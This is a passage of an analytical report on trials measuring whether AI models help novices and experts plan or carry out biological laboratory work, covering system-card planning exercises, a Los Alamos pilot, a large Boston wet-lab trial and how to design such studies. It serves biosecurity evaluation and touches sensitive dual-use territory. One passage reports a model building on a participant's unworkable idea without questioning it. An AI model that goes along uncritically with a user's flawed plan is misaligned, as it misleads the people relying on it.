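Planning exercises require more than knowledge tests do, because participants must decide for themselves which questions to ask. In the 2024 study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, RAND researchers had small teams plan an attack on paper over several weeks, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. Experts who graded the plans found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, also from 2024, gave a series of planning tasks to 100 people, half of them biology PhDs and half students. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the PhDs' answers by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

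Those results come from models that are now far out of date, and results had changed by 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan, with or without its model, and had the consulting firm Deloitte grade the plans. Zhang and colleagues say that Anthropic's trials from that period showed notable uplift, but criticize them for using so few people and only one model at a time.

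### The 2026 system cards

Developers now report planning trials in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. The trials below are all Anthropic's.

For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defense to write a complete protocol for a difficult, already published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet, but Anthropic had set fewer than 1.8 as its threshold for a notable result. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one still had two critical failures.

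The same card shows how noisy these counts are. People with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while people with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 in an earlier trial. Either the newer model was worse or the difference came from the people and conditions. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours of work over four days instead of three. A gap of one failure between two such groups isn't good evidence of progress, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.5 was only 1.3 failures.

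In another trial described in that card, ten PhD-level biologists used the model to develop scenarios for a biological catastrophe. Graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes built on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

The June 2026 card, for Claude Mythos 5, describes five teams of three, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. Anthropic reports that the teams felt moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but that every plan had critical gaps. In a chemistry trial, seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic says the model gave significant uplift, but with only three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result.

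Anthropic also ran a harmless proxy task in which pairs of people designed a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each pair had a biologist and a language-model expert, and everyone used AI. Three of the six biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one, and graders estimated that the work would have taken people without AI an average of 72.5 working days instead of 16 hours.

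If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. So the result fits Anthropic's reading that the model canceled out the specialists' advantage, but six teams are too few to establish it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialists did slightly better, although graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Neither exercise had a group without AI, so the graders could only guess how much time the model saved.

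According to the *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, Anthropic's judgment about the most serious chemical and biological risks depends mostly on how models perform in exercises where experts and non-experts work with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, reports results only modestly different from those of Mythos 5.1.

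### From a test score to a working result

A test score is evidence of a novice's real ability only if five conditions hold: the model knows the answer, the novice asks for it well, she recognizes wrong answers, she can carry out the right one, and the result works. The table shows which of these conditions each kind of study tests.

| Study | Model knows | Novice asks well | Novice recognizes a wrong answer | Novice can carry it out | Result works |
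|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model takes a knowledge test | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Novices take the test with a model | Yes | Slightly | Partly | No | No |
| People write a plan with a model | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Graders estimate |
| Novices do a proxy task by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for that task |

Novices taking a knowledge test hardly need to work out what to ask a chatbot, because they can paste in questions an expert has written. Planning exercises do test that skill, but the participants in the 2026 cards were mostly scientists with doctorates, so their results don't necessarily apply to novices.

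The invented case of a beginner repairing an antique clock shows how the five combine. Let q be the chance that she asks the question that matters, k the chance that the model answers it correctly, and c the chance that she catches a wrong answer and gets it corrected. Let e be the chance that she can do the repair as advised, and w the chance that the clock then runs, since a hidden worn part could still stop it. Her chance of success is

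q × [k + (1 − k) × c] × e × w

If q is 0.8, k is 0.6, c is 0.2, e is 0.3 and w is 0.5, she succeeds about 8% of the time. A much better model that raises k to 0.9 would bring this to 11%. Keeping the old model but practising enough to double e would bring it to 16%. A large gain in a test score can therefore come with a small gain in ability when something else is limiting the novice.

Catching errors matters more in long procedures. With the better model, a beginner who catches 60% of wrong answers instead of 20% raises the part of the formula in brackets only from 0.92 to 0.96. But if the repair depends on 20 such answers, all of which must be right, her chance of a fully correct plan rises from 19% to 44%. The protocol trial had this structure, with 18 ways to fail, which may be why trained biologists using good models still produced no complete protocol.

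Anthropic's cards suggest that novices would struggle to catch a model's errors. Testers of Mythos 5.1 found that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic's own scientists said they needed their expertise to phrase questions usefully, though they also said the model pushed back on weak ideas. Several testers of Mythos Preview thought it helped most where they knew least, but one pointed out that this impression might arise because people can't see the errors outside their own field.

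In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 83% of the novices with AI tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing models' answers. Even so, novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The models alone usually did better still, so novices must sometimes have replaced right answers with wrong ones. A novice may therefore do best on a test by copying the model's answer, but copying a procedure that contains several fatal errors will fail.

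A stronger model can improve more than k. Its follow-up questions can draw out details the novice left out, and its confidence estimates can help her spot wrong answers. It may also make her part in the planning unnecessary. When Anthropic had Mythos Preview write the virology protocol on its own, five runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than in the protocols biologists wrote with its help. If models become able to write a sound plan unaided, her skill at asking questions and catching errors will matter much less, and the formula will reduce to whether the plan is right, whether she can carry it out and whether the result works.

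Planning exercises can't test whether a person could carry out the plan, however carefully experts grade them. Anthropic says that in its own virology trial, even a protocol with a perfect score would leave a significant gap between plan and execution. The trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI users got further but finished no more often, suggests that the gap is wide for novices too.

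## Laboratory trials with novices

Only a hands-on trial can show whether people can carry out the advice they get, and biology has had very few. Hong and colleagues describe the public trials before theirs as tiny, short or both. The evidence now consists mainly of a pilot in New Mexico, Hong and colleagues' much larger trial in Massachusetts, two sentences in a British government report and a later study of the Massachusetts trial's records.

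### Ten people at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Each had to get *E. coli* bacteria to take up a DNA construct that the researchers supplied and then produce a reporter peptide. The result was checked with a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by weight. Five people had only the internet, while the other five also had o1, an OpenAI model of the time. The researchers encouraged the o1 group to use its "deep research" mode, which searches many sources before answering.

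The work took three days, and each day's work depended on the day before.

| First attempt | With ChatGPT | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Day one | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Day two | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Day three | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Whole task | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Most of the gap between the groups opened on day two, but the difference was only two people. If ChatGPT made no difference and four of the ten participants would have succeeded anyway, at least three of those four would end up in the ChatGPT group by chance about 26% of the time.

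People who failed could try once more. In the ChatGPT group, one of the two people retrying succeeded, bringing the total to four of five. In the internet group, one of the four succeeded, which should bring the total to two of five, but the paper reports three of five (60%). One of these numbers must be wrong, and nothing else in the paper shows which. The ChatGPT group therefore finished ahead by either one or two people.

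Participants also had help that a novice working alone would lack. When someone got stuck, an expert stepped in, for instance by helping a ChatGPT user write another prompt, and an expert briefly advised people before their second attempts. The results in both groups therefore partly reflect human teaching. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to separate the groups well, but added that their own help makes this conclusion uncertain.

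The researchers' observations are more useful than their counts. In early sessions, they gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that handled video and sound, expecting novices to prefer it to text. The volunteers found it distracting and went back to reading. It also kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this error, but its answers were so long that people lost time searching them for what they needed.

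### How the larger trial worked

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial that Hong and colleagues report, with about fifteen times as many people. A co-author of their paper, writing for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, says the trial tested whether novices could use AI to do laboratory tasks they otherwise could not do.

The 153 participants came from the Boston area, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they did not represent the general public, and many could probably follow a technical article even if they had hardly touched the equipment. They had 39 four-hour sessions, and the organizers forbade them to study for the tasks at home.

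The five tasks were a warm-up, three core tasks and an extension. Together they modeled a viral reverse genetics workflow, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organizers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate from one another, so the trial was a proxy for dangerous work. Each task specified only a goal and a standard to meet. Participants had to find a method, learn how the machines worked and choose supplies from a list that included unnecessary items. They could try each task as often as they liked.

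The AI group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, so refusals should have been less of an obstacle than in the RAND cyber trial. Everyone took a four-hour class in using AI before being randomly assigned to work with or without it.

The organizers also took unusual care over judging. Participants worked under code names such as "Wise Wolf". Two couriers who had no part in scoring collected the two groups' samples and shuffled them together, so the scientists measuring the results did not know who had used AI. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began and counted everyone who dropped out as a failure.

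### What the novices finished

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of 76 without it. The table combines the paper's figures with those in Active Site's summary.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
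| Extension | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The organizers released the extension only at session 23, which may partly explain why so few people finished it.

If two more people in the AI group had finished the core tasks, that group would have led by six to five, and the result would have been reported as AI helping slightly rather than failing to help. The researchers had planned for far higher success rates than they got.

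Active Site explains the low total by noting that a person had to succeed at all three core tasks, so the chances multiply. That is true, but a few people also had more than their share of the successes. If success at one core task were unrelated to success at another, only one or two people in the AI group and one in the internet group would have finished all three. Some of the clustering comes from the rules, which required people to succeed at cell culture before attempting one of the other core tasks, but allowing for this raises the expected number to only about two in each group. Some novices were presumably much better at the work than others.

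The most capable novices matter more for assessing misuse than the average novice, because they are the most likely to succeed at something dangerous. Only nine people in the trial finished the core tasks, far too few to show whether AI had helped them.

### Cell culture

Cell culture is the only core task at which a large share of people succeeded, so it gives the clearest comparison. The AI group's lead of 13.5 percentage points had a P value of 0.059, meaning that chance would produce a lead at least that large about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. The usual cutoff is 5%. The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. A test that also allowed for harm would have given a P value nearer 0.10.

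The AI group's lead was larger among the 128 people who met the trial's attendance rules. Of these, 79.7% of people with AI succeeded, against 62.5% without (P = 0.025). This is some evidence that AI helped people who attended regularly. It is weaker than the P value suggests, because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. They excluded almost equal numbers from each group, 13 and 12, which is mildly reassuring.

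AI users also succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. Participants worked on several tasks at once, so the six days partly reflect the order in which they chose to do them. Even so, this looks like the head start in the bookcase example. Gaining six days is useful in an eight-week trial but matters much less to someone with a year.

More than half of the novices in the internet group learned cell culture with no teacher and no chatbot, although the researchers had expected it to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. So novices don't necessarily need in-person teaching to learn a skill that scientists usually pass on that way. But more than 80% of each group failed the other two core tasks.

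### One estimate from five tasks

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a single model to all five tasks. The model assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related, so a clear result on one task can inform the estimate for another, and it accounts for differences in ability between participants. The estimated risk ratio for completing the core sequence is 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate is above 1 even though fewer people with AI finished the sequence, because it also reflects the other results, where the AI group was mostly ahead.

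For a hypothetical new task of the same general kind, the estimated success rate with AI is 1.42 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. If 20% of novices would succeed without AI, about 28% would succeed with it on the central estimate, with a range of 15% to 52% across the interval.

How well the pooled estimate of 1.42 applies to another task depends on how similar the five tasks are to one another and to that task. The researchers chose their statistical model after they had the data, by testing which version best predicted results left out of the fitting. The alternatives gave similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks. The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful part, because it makes a very large average effect from the mid-2025 AI models unlikely.

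The AI group had a more consistent advantage in partial progress. The researchers divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed every step except the last one of the second core task. Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17 steps, so it must have divided the work differently. Leads at 21 steps are much weaker evidence than 21 independent results, because participants had to complete the earlier steps of a task to reach the later ones. An early lead therefore carries over to the later steps.

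A second model used the furthest step each person reached, which avoids counting the same lead repeatedly. It gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI users tended to get further. That is decent evidence that AI helped people get started and keep going. But an eight-week trial can't show whether the people who got further would have finished with more time or would all have stopped at a later obstacle that AI did nothing to remove.

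### Videos, chatbots and heavy users

People in the AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. They ran fewer internet searches than the other group and used the models more than any single website. Both groups still rated YouTube the most helpful resource, but the ratings for AI were split among several models, so this doesn't show that people found video more useful than all the models combined. The preference for YouTube fits the earlier evidence on demonstrations. Hong and colleagues suggest that video may be better at conveying how to handle things and how healthy cells look.

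Many participants made little use of what the models could do. Two in five never uploaded an image, though a photograph is the easiest way to show a model what went wrong. Total use per participant ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments).

Using AI more did not clearly help. Hong and colleagues tested this only for cell culture, since the other tasks had too few successes. People who used more tokens per session had somewhat higher odds of success (odds ratio 1.39), but the confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. For uploaded images, the odds ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.52. These results neither establish nor rule out a benefit from heavier use. The researchers did not assign how much people used AI, so some might have sent many messages because their cells kept dying.

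The researchers also tested whether AI helped some people more than others. Its effect did not detectably depend on previous biology experience or previous use of AI. A test of nonverbal reasoning predicted success in the internet group (odds ratio 1.95), and the estimate for the AI group was almost as high (1.84), although it was not statistically significant. The trial therefore gave no sign that the models closed the gap between high and low scorers on the test, but it was too small to rule this out.

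The kind of task seems to have mattered more. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. On the second core task, the models had to do some of the design work and often got it wrong. AI users made their first supply requests sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right supplies.

The trial gave novices some advantages that someone working alone wouldn't have. They had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, some of the work was simpler than the real thing, and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one procedure. But they could work only four hours a day, couldn't read about the tasks in the evening and had to stop after eight weeks. It is hard to say whether the advantages or the restrictions matter more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because better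 models and tools have appeared since.

### What the UK's AI Security Institute found

The AI Security Institute, the British government body that commissioned the RAND cyber trial, has run its own laboratory studies but published very little about them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers the hands-on findings in two sentences. Novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and those who interacted with it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed.

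The report gives no number of participants, no success rate and no comparison with people who lacked AI. Without a comparison, the first finding doesn't conflict with the Hong trial. Novices with AI also succeeded in that trial at a task that experts had considered difficult, but so did 42 of 76 novices without AI.

The second finding differs from what Hong and colleagues saw. The institute's participants may have benefited more from each conversation, or had tasks that suited the models better. But the amount of interaction during an experiment is a poor measure of how much AI helps. People who give up on the first day stop asking questions, while those who are doing well reach new stages and have new things to ask about, so success could cause interaction as easily as the reverse. To tell which causes which, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use the model more.

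The same report found that non-experts who used AI to write protocols for viral recovery had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This measures writing rather than hands-on skill. UK AISI scores protocols on a ten-point scale and checked the scale by trying selected protocols in a real laboratory, but that doesn't mean the non-experts carried out what they had written.

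Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* confuses writing a protocol with carrying it out. It reports that AI makes a non-expert almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol, and adds that the institute tested the capability in a laboratory. The underlying figure, 4.7, is an odds ratio. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, odds 4.7 times as high would mean 54% in the AI group, or 2.7 times as many people. That is still a large gain, far larger than any in the Hong trial, and the contrast is a reason to doubt that better plans turn into finished work at anything like the same rate.

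### Why the novices failed

Many readers took the Hong trial as evidence that tacit skill is the barrier, since users failed despite the models' extensive knowledge. That reading assumes the users had good advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), written for SecureBio and RAND, checked this assumption using the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the second core task. That task began with a planning step that could be done entirely at a computer.

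In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested supplies for the task, and 56 of them passed the planning step because their requests included the right items. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to succeed, which made handling look like the main problem. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong items. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks for what each person actually used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had a workable plan.

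| Outcome for the AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested supplies | 17 |
| Last attempt followed an unworkable plan | 31 |
| Workable plan, but no success | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

About two-thirds of the 48 people who started and failed had an unworkable plan at the end, so they would have failed even with better manual skills. Dividing the 12 successes by the 29 workable plans gives a success rate of 41% for the physical work, about twice the original figure.

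Rodriguez and colleagues are right to say only that the rate "could be as high as" 41%, because nobody knows how the 31 people with unworkable plans would have done with good ones. If bad planners also tend to be clumsy or careless at the bench, the 41% describes an unusually able group. The figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 29 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 59%.

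Classifying people by their last attempt can also misidentify why they failed. A participant with a workable plan might fail because of poor handling, wrongly blame the plan and switch to a worse one. The recoding would then count her as a planning failure. Conversely, someone who found a workable plan only in the final days and had no time to carry it out could be counted as a handling failure. Establishing how often either happened would require a record of every attempt.

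The 41% also doesn't show how much AI helped, because the recoding that Rodriguez and colleagues describe covers only the AI group. A fair comparison would need the internet group's plans recoded the same way. In the original analysis the two groups asked for the right supplies at similar rates, so many of the internet group's apparent planning successes may have been false as well. If recoding also left 29 people in the internet group with workable plans, the 14 who succeeded at the task would give a 48% success rate for the physical work, higher than the AI group's. Even that comparison would be unreliable, because AI may change who ends up with a workable plan, so the people being compared might not be alike.

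Mak also co-wrote the SecureBio essay that calls the tacit knowledge barrier a myth, so she had a position on the question before this analysis. Regardless of her position, the counts support a narrower conclusion. Many of the novices never had sound instructions to follow, so the trial's null result can't show that physical skill alone stopped them.

### What better models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made and cope much better with badly written prompts. Novices write many such prompts, so the second improvement may matter as much as the first. The researchers conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift.

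The trial's counts allow a rough guess at how much greater the total would have been with better models. If those models had given all 60 people who started the second core task a workable plan, and nothing else had changed, the total would have depended on how well the 31 people with bad plans handled the physical work.

| Their success rate with a good plan | Successes out of 77 | Risk ratio against the internet group |
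|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 0.8 |
| 21% | 18 | 1.3 |
| 41% | 25 | 1.8 |

Under the most generous of these assumptions, AI would nearly double the success rate on this task. Under the middle one, that the 31 would have done half as well as the others, AI would raise the success rate by about a quarter. The 0.8 in the top row is the trial's actual result.

These figures leave out some likely effects of newer models, which might also help people at the bench by reading their photographs better or asking what they had done, and might get some of the 17 non-starters to start. The figures also cover only one task, while the main outcome required three. A perfect plan for the second core task would not have changed the AI group's 82% failure rate on the third.

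The larger uncertainty is whether novices would act on the correct answers a model gives in testing. Asking a 2026 model the questions that novices asked in 2025 tests only the model's answers. A trial with a new group of novices would be needed to show whether they recognize the better answers, follow them exactly, or stop at the same place for another reason.

### Newer trials

Nobody seems to have published such a trial by early December 2026. The closest large study, by Aguirre and colleagues, began after the Hong trial ended and had almost the same number of participants, 157, but all its tasks were on computers. No public trial appears to compare trained biologists working at the bench with and without AI, although the planning exercises suggest that people with some training can question a model better than novices can. Active Site would like to see tests of PhD students and of practical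 skills such as chemical synthesis.

It has also said it will repeat its trial as models improve. The newest models in the 2025 trial were GPT-5, which participants could use from day 28 of 39, and Claude Opus 4.1, which they could use from day 35. For most of the eight weeks, participants used models that are now about a year and a half old.

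## Designing uplift studies that go beyond knowledge tests

A repeat of the trial by Hong and colleagues could miss a real benefit of AI even if the models were much better. Only nine of the 153 novices finished the core tasks, and with so few successes, a trial of that size can reliably detect only a very large effect.

### Why a low success rate hides an effect

Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial from pilot simulations, which suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. At those rates, the trial needed about 75 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. In the trial itself, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group finished. The researchers calculate that, at the internet group's actual rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.

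With 75 people per group, the planned success rates would give about 14 successes without AI and 30 with it. Chance typically shifts a gap like that by about five people either way, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 16. But if 6.6% succeed without AI, doubling the odds raises the rate only to 12.3%, or about nine successes instead of five. Chance typically shifts that gap by nearly four people, about as much as the gap. In about one trial in seven, the AI group would have no more successes than the other group.

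| Scenario | Without AI | With AI | Expected successes per 75 people | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned rates | 18.8% | 40.4% | 14 and 30 | 90% |
| Forecasters' rates | 12% | 27% | 9 and 20 | About 75% |
| Actual base rate, odds doubled | 6.6% | 12.3% | 5 and 9 | 36% |
| Actual base rate, odds tripled | 6.6% | 17.4% | 5 and 13 | 73% |

A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at this base rate would need about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

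The simulations assumed that 53% of the internet group would succeed at cell culture, and 55.3% did. For the other two core tasks, they assumed success rates of 58.5% and 42%, but the actual rates were 18% and 12%. They also assumed that AI would help least with cell culture and most with the second core task, but the reverse happened.

Measuring performance more finely can partly make up for a small sample. Under a common conversion, an odds ratio of 2 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.38 standard deviations on an underlying score. If researchers could measure that score directly, 75 people per group would give them about a 75% chance of detecting the difference, twice the chance they get from pass-or-fail results. When nearly everyone fails, pass-or-fail results don't distinguish a person who almost passed from one who never started. Hong and colleagues preregistered an intermediate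 milestone for each task, but they placed the milestones late in the procedures, so these also didn't distinguish people who got halfway from people who got nowhere. Their later analysis of the furthest step each person reached was more informative.

### What the forecasters expected

While the trial was still running, Active Site asked outside specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) to predict its results. They expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

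The forecasters were too optimistic about novices in general and about AI in particular. The trial had little power to detect a modest effect, but it is fairly strong evidence against the 15-point gain they predicted. The AI group finished 1.4 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 points behind to 7 points ahead. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments.

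Before seeing the results, the forecasters also stated how various outcomes would change their estimates of biological risk. After they saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates moved much closer together. The estimates could still be wrong, especially since they drew on a trial of 2025 models. But when forecasters write down their expectations in advance, they can't say afterward that they expected the result all along, and readers can see what the forecasters learned from the trial.

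### Choosing the task

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded from the Los Alamos pilot that the hardest part of designing an uplift study is choosing the task. They argue that the task should be safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective, in that order of importance.

A safe task uses nothing hazardous and can't produce a hazard through any likely mistake. This matters more than in an ordinary laboratory because these studies deliberately recruit novices. Romero-Severson and colleagues also want observers present the whole time.

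A resolving task is one that almost nobody can complete without AI, since AI can't add much if most of the comparison group succeeds anyway. The study behind this definition used a task that didn't meet it, though the researchers had helped participants who got stuck. But a base rate near zero can make a small effect hard to detect. If nobody in the internet group of the Hong trial had finished, four finishers in the AI group would have fallen just short of statistical significance (P = 0.06), and five would have reached it.

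A representative task resembles something that the kind of person under study might attempt, with equipment that person might have. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that finding a task that is both representative and resolving would take an immense number of trial runs. They would start with a representative task and make it harder, for example by limiting time or mislabeling samples. But AI may be unusually good or bad at dealing with the added obstacle. A study could then show that AI has a large effect on spotting wrong labels but provide little information about the original task.

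Segmentation means dividing the procedure into parts that everyone attempts, even people who failed the previous part. The Los Alamos pilot didn't do this, and six of its ten participants never reached day three on their first attempt, so the pilot shows little about what AI contributed on that day. The Hong trial did it only partly, because people had to succeed at cell culture before starting one of the other core tasks. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effect of AI on a single task from the effects of this rule and of the order in which people chose to work. Segmentation shows where people fail, but not how often they would complete the whole procedure, because they start each part with good materials and their earlier mistakes don't carry over.

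Objectivity means relying on measurements instead of an observer's impression. In the pilot, three people in the internet group and four in the ChatGPT group got through all three days within two attempts, but mass spectrometry confirmed the peptide for only two and three of them, respectively. One person in each group had apparently done everything right but had no confirmed peptide. The pilot's text gives conflicting totals for the internet group, so the counts for that group come from the pilot's participant-by-participant table.

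### Description or significance tests

Romero-Severson and colleagues would not design these studies for statistical power. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that outcomes are too hard to measure, for formal tests of whether uplift occurred. They would instead record the number and type of mistakes at each stage and give equal weight to notes on how people use the AI. The pilot partly supports this approach, since its most useful findings, such as the imaginary red button, came from watching people.

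One proposed rule of thumb for sample size is that the AI group should be about as large as the inverse of the probability that a real attacker would give up after a failure. If a determined person has a 1% chance of quitting, 100 participants would be a reasonable start. The rationale is that researchers want to catch uplift that happens about 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up is different from the chance of succeeding, and even if both were 1%, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one success. Raising that to 95% would take about 300 people.

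People who run larger trials are less willing to drop formal methods. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had worked on uplift studies. (Two of the paper's authors also worked on the Hong trial.) One interviewee recommended estimating the size of the effect instead of only testing its direction. Several valued the studies' detailed logs, but only as a complement to a sound design.

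It seems better to include a comparison group and report estimates with intervals. Without a comparison group, a researcher who watches ten people struggle with a chatbot's bad advice can't tell how many would have struggled as much with a search engine. Estimates with intervals also avoid much of what Romero-Severson and colleagues dislike about significance tests, because they don't require a yes-or-no conclusion. Their best argument is that regulators don't currently need a single go/no-go answer from these studies. But Paskov and colleagues report that such studies increasingly inform decisions about releasing models, so that argument is weaker than it was.

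### Lessons from running a large trial

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Hong trial who works at METR, drew five lessons from it in a February 2026 METR post. The most awkward is that a trial like this takes many weeks to run, while a company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out during the trial, and the paper appeared six months after the last session.

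Righetti proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first, to check whether the quick written tests that companies run on each model still predict how well people do physical work. He doesn't think companies should run a trial for every release. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly propose using large trials to find exactly where AI helps, then turning those moments into text, video and audio for testing later models. Rodriguez and colleagues did part of this when they used the Hong trial's records to study how 2026 models handle the errors that novices made in 2025.

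The proposal works only if a company can correct its mistake. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards as long as the model is available only through its own service. Righetti recognizes that it can't do this once people have downloaded the model. His schedule also fails if the stakes are too high to wait for the next trial.

He also says that a shortage of skilled people, especially people who can run operations well, limits these trials more than money does. The trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, compared with his estimates of about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of written biology questions. Companies can rerun a written test cheaply, but he points out that most become too easy for new models within months.

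Righetti is probably right that cost isn't the main obstacle to another trial of the same size, but it could be for a trial large enough to detect a doubling of the odds. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 880 people would cost about $11 million. The real figure would be lower because, he says, most of the costs are fixed. Participant pay would still add up, since each person in the Hong trial could attend 156 paid hours.

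He also warns that the trial covered only novices doing laboratory work. Studying whether AI helps expert teams design something new would be much harder, and he wants researchers to start piloting such studies now. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed says that researchers have to restrict a misuse scenario to one pathway to study it at all, and that finding no uplift on that pathway doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

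Righetti thinks trials may also underestimate how much AI can help people, because they measure the model together with the participants' skill in using it. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour class, and many still never uploaded a photograph. An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues expected that a complete beginner with AI might show little uplift today but considerably more after six months of learning to use it. Another interviewee said that people often confuse how well people do with AI now with how well they will do with the same model in a few years. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well people will do with it later, which no trial can measure directly.

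Finally, Righetti thinks AI companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary. Safeguards take months to develop, so a company that starts only after an alarming result will be late.

### Comparing one model with the next

Trials that compare AI with no AI are also becoming harder to run, as METR learned from its studies of software developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in the first study, in early 2025. For a second study that August, METR recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

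More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Becker and colleagues think this probably made AI look less useful than it was, because the developers it helps most stayed out of the study. They also blame a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour. In addition, they couldn't reliably measure how long a task took when a developer had several AI agents working at once.

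Laboratory trials could run into the same refusals. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who would not accept random assignment. Few people refuse on principle to learn bench work without a chatbot, but refusals may become more common among students who have used one for every assignment since school.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a way around the problem. In a pilot published in November, all participants had AI and the same task, which was to make a program that fine-tunes a model run faster. The researchers gave each participant eight hours of active working time and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

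Nobody has to give up AI in this design, and a fixed task lets researchers compare later models with earlier ones. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes something similar with about 50 one-hour coding tasks and estimates the cost at roughly $10,000 per model. It stresses that each model needs new participants, since an engineer who has already seen a task will do it better the second time. This practice effect would be even stronger in manual work, which is one reason a bench version would cost far more.

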